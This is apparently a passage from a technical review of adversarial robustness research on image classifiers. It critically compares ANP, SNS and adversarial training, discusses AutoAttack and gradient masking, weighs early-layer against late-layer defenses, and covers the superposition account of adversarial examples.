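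ANP leads in the other two attack columns, but neither lead makes up for its lower score under PGD. The group labels the BIM column "BPDA", after the technique of replacing a gradient-blocking operation with a smooth approximation. The technique helps against random resizing, but a network trained with ANP contains no such operation, so for ANP the test is only a short iterative attack. PAT scores almost the same under five-step BIM as under PGD, while ANP drops from 43.5% to 28.9%, and on ResNet-18 from 54.0% to 29.9%. An attacker who can run the five-step attack can also run PGD, so ANP should be judged by the lower figure. The steep drop also suggests that a stronger attack could lower ANP's score further.

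The C&W attack seems to have been weak in this experiment, because it failed on 8.2% of images even against the ordinary network. In the neuron sensitivity paper, C&W reduced the accuracy of the ordinary VGG-16 to 0.0% and that of PAT to 13.4%, far below the 42.4% here.

The two methods differed even less in the black-box tests, which used adversarial images made on other networks. On VGG-16, ANP correctly classified 84.4% of the transferred PGD images and PAT 85.5%. PAT did better on these images than on clean ones, so they can't have been very hard for it.

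ANP looks more useful as an addition to adversarial training. Adding it raised accuracy under PGD from 41.4% to 44.3% for PAT and from 47.6% to 49.8% for TRADES, and lowered clean accuracy by about one point in both cases. However, ANP with TRADES reached only 48.5% under FGSM. It is a warning sign of gradient masking when a one-step attack like FGSM lowers accuracy more than PGD does, but the gap here is small and may only mean that the PGD attack was poorly tuned. Either way, the combination's robust accuracy is at most 48.5%, so its gain over TRADES alone is at most about one point, unless stronger attacks lower the accuracy of TRADES alone by more than they lower the combination's.

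### Ordinary image damage

ANP leads most clearly on corruption robustness. The group tested it on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of damage at five levels of severity. The mean corruption error (mCE) divides a network's errors on each kind of damage by those of an ordinary network, then averages the results, so the ordinary network scores 100 and lower is better. The group also used CIFAR-10-P, which contains short sequences of frames in which the damage changes gradually. The mean flip rate (mFR) measures how often the network's prediction changes from one frame to the next, again with the ordinary network at 100.

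| VGG-16 network | Clean error (%) | mCE | mFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| PAT | 16.9 | 98.1 | 121.8 |
| FGSM training | 13.9 | 85.7 | 131.2 |
| Ensemble training | 12.5 | 81.8 | 108.3 |
| Free training | 11.1 | 92.5 | 115.6 |
| ANP | 8.3 | 75.7 | 79.2 |

Part of the lead in mCE comes from ANP's high clean accuracy. PAT misclassifies 16.9% of clean images, so it can hardly do well on slightly corrupted ones. The group defines a relative mCE that subtracts the clean error but does not report it in the results table. The flip rate depends less on clean accuracy because it measures consistency, and ANP is the only defense in the table that improves on the ordinary network's flip rate.

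The averages also obscure large differences between kinds of damage. In the neuron sensitivity paper, PAT kept 79.5% accuracy under the heaviest random noise, while the ordinary network fell to 39.9%. PAT's mCE is still 98.1, so it must do worse than the ordinary network on some other kinds of damage. The methods compared with ANP are all defenses against attacks, except for one network trained on random noise, which scored 117.2, so the comparison doesn't show how ANP would do against methods designed for corruption.

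The group also measured an "empirical boundary distance". For each image, they picked 1,000 random directions, moved the image along each one until the network's prediction changed, and kept the shortest distance. The average was 47.36 for ANP, 42.23 for PAT and 29.46 for the ordinary network. They take this as evidence that ANP produces the most robust networks, but PAT did better than ANP under PGD.

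The two measures can disagree because a chosen change can move a score far more than a random one of the same size, as with the toy classifier in the background section. Even 1,000 random directions mostly miss the ones an attacker would use, so the boundary distance is closer to a test of resistance to random noise. It agrees better with the corruption results than with the attack results.

### AutoAttack and later tests

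Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed AutoAttack to avoid tuning attacks for each defense. They traced many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the loss it tries to raise. Their version, APGD, starts with a large step size and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image found so far.

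The usual loss is a problem when a network is very confident. If the correct class has a probability extremely close to 1, the computer rounds the gradient to zero and PGD has nothing to follow. A designer can cause this without making the network any more robust, simply by multiplying all its scores by a large number. Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference of logits ratio (logits are the class scores):

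$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 10 and the next two score 7 and 4, the ratio is −3/6 = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 does not change the ratio.

AutoAttack runs APGD with cross-entropy loss and with a version of the DLR loss that targets specific wrong classes. It also runs FAB, which looks for the smallest input change that alters the model's prediction, and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

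Croce and Hein tested 49 published models without random components and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. One defense's robust accuracy fell from 66.9% to 26.9%. The drops were much smaller for adversarial training, from 47.0% to 44.0% for the standard PGD version, from 56.4% to 53.1% for TRADES, and from 46.2% to 41.5% for free training.

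SNS and ANP appear to have no published AutoAttack results and no independent reproductions. Croce and Hein's main tables include neither method. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), which Xianglong Liu co-authored, tests a faster successor to AutoAttack on 35 CIFAR-10 models, but its main results include neither method. The main attack tables in the group's 23-metric framework also omit both.

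SNS includes adversarial training, so it would probably lose only a few points under AutoAttack. It is harder to guess whether it would keep its two-point lead over PAT, because stronger attacks lower some defenses more than others. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example with ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10. Under 500 steps of PGD, standard adversarial training kept 43.5% accuracy and MART, a later variant, kept 51.5%. Under the paper's new attack, the figures were 41.2% and 45.6%, so MART's lead shrank from eight points to about four. ANP on its own would probably lose more than SNS under AutoAttack, given how far its accuracy fell between five-step BIM and PGD.

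On RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, the top CIFAR-10 model under the usual budget of 8 has a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026. SNS's 39.6% came from an easier test, but the networks are not comparable because the leading model is far larger and was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. On RobustBench's separate leaderboard for corruption, the best models classify 92.78% of corrupted CIFAR-10 images correctly. ANP has no comparable figure because its mCE is relative to the group's own ordinary network.

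The second entry on the main leaderboard also works on hidden layers. It adds MeanSparse to the leading model, an operation that suppresses small variations in the hidden layers' outputs. This raised the score under AutoAttack to 75.28%, but an attack adapted to MeanSparse lowered it to 73.10%, slightly below the leading model's score without MeanSparse.

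## Whether early or late layers are the weak point

Liu's group gives opposite advice about where in a network to intervene. On VGG-16, ANP worked best with noise in the first four of the 13 convolutional layers. SNS worked best on the last six, conv8 to conv13, with all earlier layers frozen. (Confusingly, both papers call their chosen layers the "top" ones.)

### Where ANP's noise helps

Liu and colleagues compared layers in four ways, all with VGG-16 on CIFAR-10:

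- They added noise to the first few layers, and in separate networks to the last few. Counting from the input, robustness peaked at four layers. Counting from the output, it rose as the group grew, especially once early layers joined.
- They added noise to one layer at a time. Robustness fell as the noisy layer moved deeper.
- They added noise to pairs of layers. With layer 1 fixed, the best partner was layer 4. With layer 7 fixed, it was layer 13.
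- They took a network trained with ANP and replaced the stored mean and variance of one batch normalization layer with those of an ordinary network. Replacements in early layers did the most harm.

The first two experiments directly support the claim about early layers, but the pairs fit it less well. With layer 7 fixed, every partner was a later layer, and the best one was the furthest from the input. The swapped statistics are also hard to interpret, because one network's stored values don't suit another's weights. A mismatch in layer 1 passes through twelve more convolutional layers and one in layer 13 through none, so an early swap would probably do more harm in any network, robust or not.

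The group tested all of these networks with one-step FGSM at a budget of 8 and with the corruption benchmark. FGSM is a poor test here because the group's own FGSM-trained network did badly under PGD. The ranking of layers could therefore change under a stronger attack. The group also injected the same amount of noise into each layer, even though the layers' outputs have different scales.

Adding noise to early layers might also train the network better even if early layers are no weaker than late ones. An attack changes the input picture, so noise in layer 1 resembles what an attacked picture produces there, and all the later layers have to learn to handle that noise. Noise in layer 13 reaches only the final classification step. Liu and colleagues write that the reasons for the difference "remain unclear".

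### The theorem

The ANP paper also offers a theorem. For a network with three layers, weight matrices $W_1$ to $W_3$, and noise $\epsilon_1$ to $\epsilon_3$ added to the input of each layer, it reads:

$$\lVert F_{W,\epsilon}(x)-F_W(x)\rVert \le \lVert W_3W_2W_1\epsilon_1\rVert+\lVert W_3W_2\epsilon_2\rVert+\lVert W_3\epsilon_3\rVert$$

The left side is the distance between the network's outputs with and without noise. Noise added at early layers passes through more matrices than noise added at late layers. Liu and colleagues conclude that early layers have a stronger effect on clean accuracy and are more critical to robustness.

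They describe the two outputs as coming from networks trained with and without ANP, but the same weights $W$ appear in both, so the theorem is about a single fixed network with the noise switched on and off. Training with ANP changes the weights, and the finished network runs without noise, so the theorem doesn't apply to a comparison of the two trained networks.

Passing through more matrices doesn't necessarily make a term larger either. Suppose, in an example not taken from the paper, that each of three layers multiplies its input by one number and the noise is 0.1 at every layer. If all three weights are 2, the terms are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, so the earliest noise has the largest bound. If all three are 0.5, the terms are 0.0125, 0.025 and 0.05, so the latest noise does. The argument holds only if the layers amplify noise, and the paper does not measure whether VGG-16's layers do.

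The inequality can also fail as printed. One counterexample is a network with two inputs and two layers. The first layer passes both values on unchanged, ReLU follows, and the second layer subtracts the second value from the first. For the inputs 1 and −1, ReLU gives 1 and 0, and the output is 1. Adding 0.1 to both inputs gives 1.1 and −0.9, which ReLU turns into 1.1 and 0, so the output changes by 0.1. The theorem's bound is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, because multiplying the matrices together lets the two changes cancel, but in the network ReLU removes one of them. A valid bound would multiply together the largest factors by which each matrix can stretch its input, and the objections above apply to it too.

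### The case for late layers

*Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* uses the same kind of targeted attacks that the group used to link sensitive neurons to wrong answers. For each of the ten target classes in CIFAR-10, the group listed the sensitive neurons in each layer of VGG-16. For each layer, they then divided the number of neurons on all ten lists by the number on at least one. The lists overlapped heavily in early layers and differed a lot in late ones. ResNet-18 showed the same pattern for ten ImageNet classes.

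The group attributes the overlap to early layers responding to simple features that pictures of all classes share. This is plausible, but it isn't a reason to intervene in late layers instead. If every attack disturbs the same early neurons, those neurons could be a shared weak point and so worth training first. The overlap may also have little to do with attacks, because output size affects the ranking and the same early neurons may have large outputs for almost any picture. Ranking the neurons again with random noise in place of attacks would help to check this.

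The second piece of evidence is that the sensitivity ratio grows with depth, for example from 1.18 in conv10 to 1.88 in conv13 of the ordinary VGG-16. Late layers change the most, but much of that change comes from the layers before them.

The choice of conv8 to conv13 came from a third experiment. The group applied SNS to more and more layers, starting from the output, and froze the rest. Applying it to the last six layers worked best for both VGG-16 and ResNet-18. But this experiment changed both which layers were penalized and which could learn. Extending SNS to earlier layers may have hurt because the penalty works poorly there or because retraining their weights was harmful.

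### Damage that starts early and shows late

Both sets of findings could be true. Suppose an attack changes the first layer's output by 5%, and each of the next twelve layers multiplies the relative error by 1.3. By the thirteenth layer the error is about 116%. The last layer looks the worst, although it amplifies the error no more than the others. Halving the error in the first layer would halve the final error, and so would halving the multiplier at any one later layer. You therefore can't tell much about where the fault lies from the size of the error in each layer. The best layer to train may be the one that training can stabilize with the smallest loss of clean accuracy.

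Real networks are less symmetrical, because late layers receive only the early layers' output. If the early layers respond to an attacked image of a ship exactly as they would to an image of a frog, no later layer can tell the two apart. A direct test is to freeze normally trained early layers, train only the late ones against attacks, and measure how robust the network becomes.

### Retraining one part of a network

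Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) ran this test in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*. They split each network into six modules at the points where it reduces the picture's resolution. They trained the whole network, either on clean pictures or with adversarial training, then reset some modules to random weights and retrained those with the other method, keeping the rest frozen. They used two VGG and two ResNet networks on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They tested the networks against PGD with 200 steps, compared with ten in the SNS experiments.

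On CIFAR-10, networks were robust only if their early modules had been trained on adversarial images. Adversarially retraining only the late modules did not make a network robust. Conversely, retraining just the first two modules of a robust network on clean images removed its robustness and barely changed its clean accuracy. Siddiqui and Breuel went through ResNet-18 layer by layer and found that the first layer gave the largest gain and that the gains leveled off after seven layers.

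Siddiqui and Breuel call retraining the early layers "both necessary and sufficient" for robustness. "Sufficient" is too strong for ImageNet, where the middle modules also mattered. The ImageNet experiment was also more limited, with one-step adversarial training at a budget of 4. They present the accuracies mostly as curves and say the absolute numbers aren't important for comparing layers.

They also plotted the hidden outputs of ResNet-50 in two dimensions. The outputs for clean and attacked images already differed after the first block and hardly overlapped after the fourth, as one would expect if the damage starts early and grows. In an adversarially trained network, the two distributions matched closely at every stage. Reducing many dimensions to two can distort distances, but three methods gave consistent results.

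SNS's accuracy is hard to reconcile with Siddiqui and Breuel's retraining results. Conv8 is the first layer of VGG-16's fourth module, so SNS freezes the first three modules and trains the rest, which is one of the splits they tested. They found that retraining the late layers doesn't produce robustness, yet SNS kept 39.6% accuracy under PGD, more than the fully trained PAT network.

SNS starts from an ordinary network, and Liu's group reports that the early neurons stayed highly sensitive afterwards, so earlier adversarial training of the frozen layers is unlikely to explain the difference. The penalty on sensitive neurons is also an unlikely explanation, since the control that stabilized random neurons still reached 35.5%. The starting weights may matter, because SNS adjusts existing weights, whereas Siddiqui and Breuel started the retrained modules from random ones.

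The remaining possible explanation is that ten steps of PGD were too few and left the SNS score too high, though the group's black-box attacks gave no sign of this. Running 200 steps on the SNS network would be an easy way to check. Until someone does, Siddiqui and Breuel's result deserves more weight on where vulnerability arises, because they covered more networks, used a longer attack and tested the early and late parts in both directions.

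### Defenses built around chosen layers

Khalooei, Homayounpour and Amirmazlaghani (2022), in *Layer-wise Regularized Adversarial Training using Layers Sustainability Analysis framework*, calculate a relative error for each layer, much like the sensitivity ratio, and flag the layers where it is unusually high. They then add a penalty on the error in those layers to adversarial training. For VGG-19 and WideResNet, the flagged layers were the first and second.

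This looks like the opposite of the growth with depth that Liu's group found. The difference may come from how the two measures average. Suppose an attack changes two neurons by 1 each, and their clean outputs are 10 and 0.1. Liu's group divides each neuron's change by its clean output, which gives 0.1 and 10, and averages the two ratios to get 5.05. Khalooei and colleagues treat the layer as a whole, and their formula gives 0.14. Neurons with near-zero output, which are probably common in late layers, dominate the first figure and hardly affect the second.

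The resulting defense has been tested only lightly, since the accuracy tables cover only FGSM. At a budget of about 8, the penalty raised VGG-19's accuracy from 72.2% to 73.4% and WideResNet's from 47.1% to 48.2%. The improvement of 8.52 that Khalooei and colleagues report for VGG-19 is a sum over five budgets, including zero, so the average gain is 1.7 points. They compared penalties on different layers only for a small network that separates two interlocking half-circles of points. Penalizing the last hidden layer worked best there, and that layer also had the highest relative error. This supports penalizing the layer with the largest error, which isn't always near the input.

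Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani (2024), in *First line of defense*, change only the first layer and use no adversarial training on CIFAR-10. In ResNet-20 they enlarge the filters from 3 by 3 to 15 by 15, raise their number from 16 to 256, and add a step that keeps only the largest value in each 5-by-5 patch. The idea is to smooth out the perturbation before it reaches the rest of the network. At a budget of 1, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.4% to 55.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 83.1%. The main results use that budget, and the supplement gives the larger ones:

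| ResNet-20 with the new first layer | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 40 steps | 60.2% | 36.8% | 11.0% | 0.9% |
| AutoAttack | 55.2% | 27.1% | 3.0% | 0.0% |

So a better first layer helps against very small perturbations, but at the usual budget of 8 this one gives no protection. The results don't contradict Siddiqui and Breuel, because their early layers learned from attacked pictures, whereas Suresh and colleagues changed the design of the first layer and trained it in the ordinary way.

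*DeepDefense* (Lin, Yeap and Kiringa, 2025), a more recent defense, also starts from the first layer. It trains a layer's output to point in the same direction as the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. In a CIFAR-10 network, applying this to the first layer gave 73.2% accuracy under PGD, and applying it to the first three layers gave 74.6%, compared with 24.6% for standard adversarial training.

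These figures drop under a stronger attack, a targeted version of APGD, which is one of the attacks in AutoAttack. The first-layer version fell to 21.5% and the three-layer version to 19.4%, both below adversarial training at 28.0%. Such a large drop suggests gradient masking. Lin and colleagues also list an AutoAttack accuracy of 86.3% for the undefended network, which can't be right, because targeted APGD alone reduced that network's accuracy to 0.0%. They did not try their method on late layers only, so the experiment couldn't have shown that early layers are special even if the defense had worked.

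### Overlapping features

Other researchers look for the cause of adversarial vulnerability in how networks store information, which could affect any layer. In this work, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of fur. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with 512 neurons can have at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it can represent more features if their directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. Ordinary pictures activate few features at once, so the overlaps do little harm.

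An attacker can exploit many small overlaps between features at once. Suppose a network's "frog" feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 40 other features. Raising one of those features by 0.2 raises the frog feature by only 0.02, but raising all 40 raises it by 0.8, even with no frog in the picture.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the data increased superposition, and the networks generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition. The one exception was a dip in vulnerability when features settled into opposite pairs, so the arrangement of the overlaps matters as well as the amount.

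Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a full-sized network, so for ResNet-18 Gorton and Lewis could test only whether adversarial training changes superposition. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's output from a small number of features, on all four stages of the network. The autoencoders did better on adversarially trained networks, which suggests less superposition, but only indirectly, since robust networks may have simpler layer outputs for other reasons.

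Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derive the best attack on a small linear network from its weights. To move the answer from class $j$ to class $k$, the perturbation should follow

$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k-w_j)$$

where $W_e$ compresses the input and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions the network reads for the two classes. Attacks found by PGD matched this prediction closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score 0.

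The formula and PGD should agree in a linear network with or without superposition, because the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores and PGD follows gradients. Overlap does affect which inputs the attack changes. If the class directions were all at right angles, the attack would only need to change the evidence for the two competing classes, but with overlap, changing the evidence for unrelated classes also helps. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, likewise cautions that an attack formula alone does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

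Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. In their experiments with larger image classifiers, they studied the final classification step, where they narrowed the network to force the classes to overlap. Gorton and Lewis expect the problem to build up through the network, as the attacker exploits overlaps in one layer and passes the corrupted features to the next. That would fit a relative error that grows with depth, but it doesn't yet explain why retraining the early layers mattered so much more in Siddiqui and Breuel's experiments. One way to find out would be to measure superposition in each module before and after such retraining.
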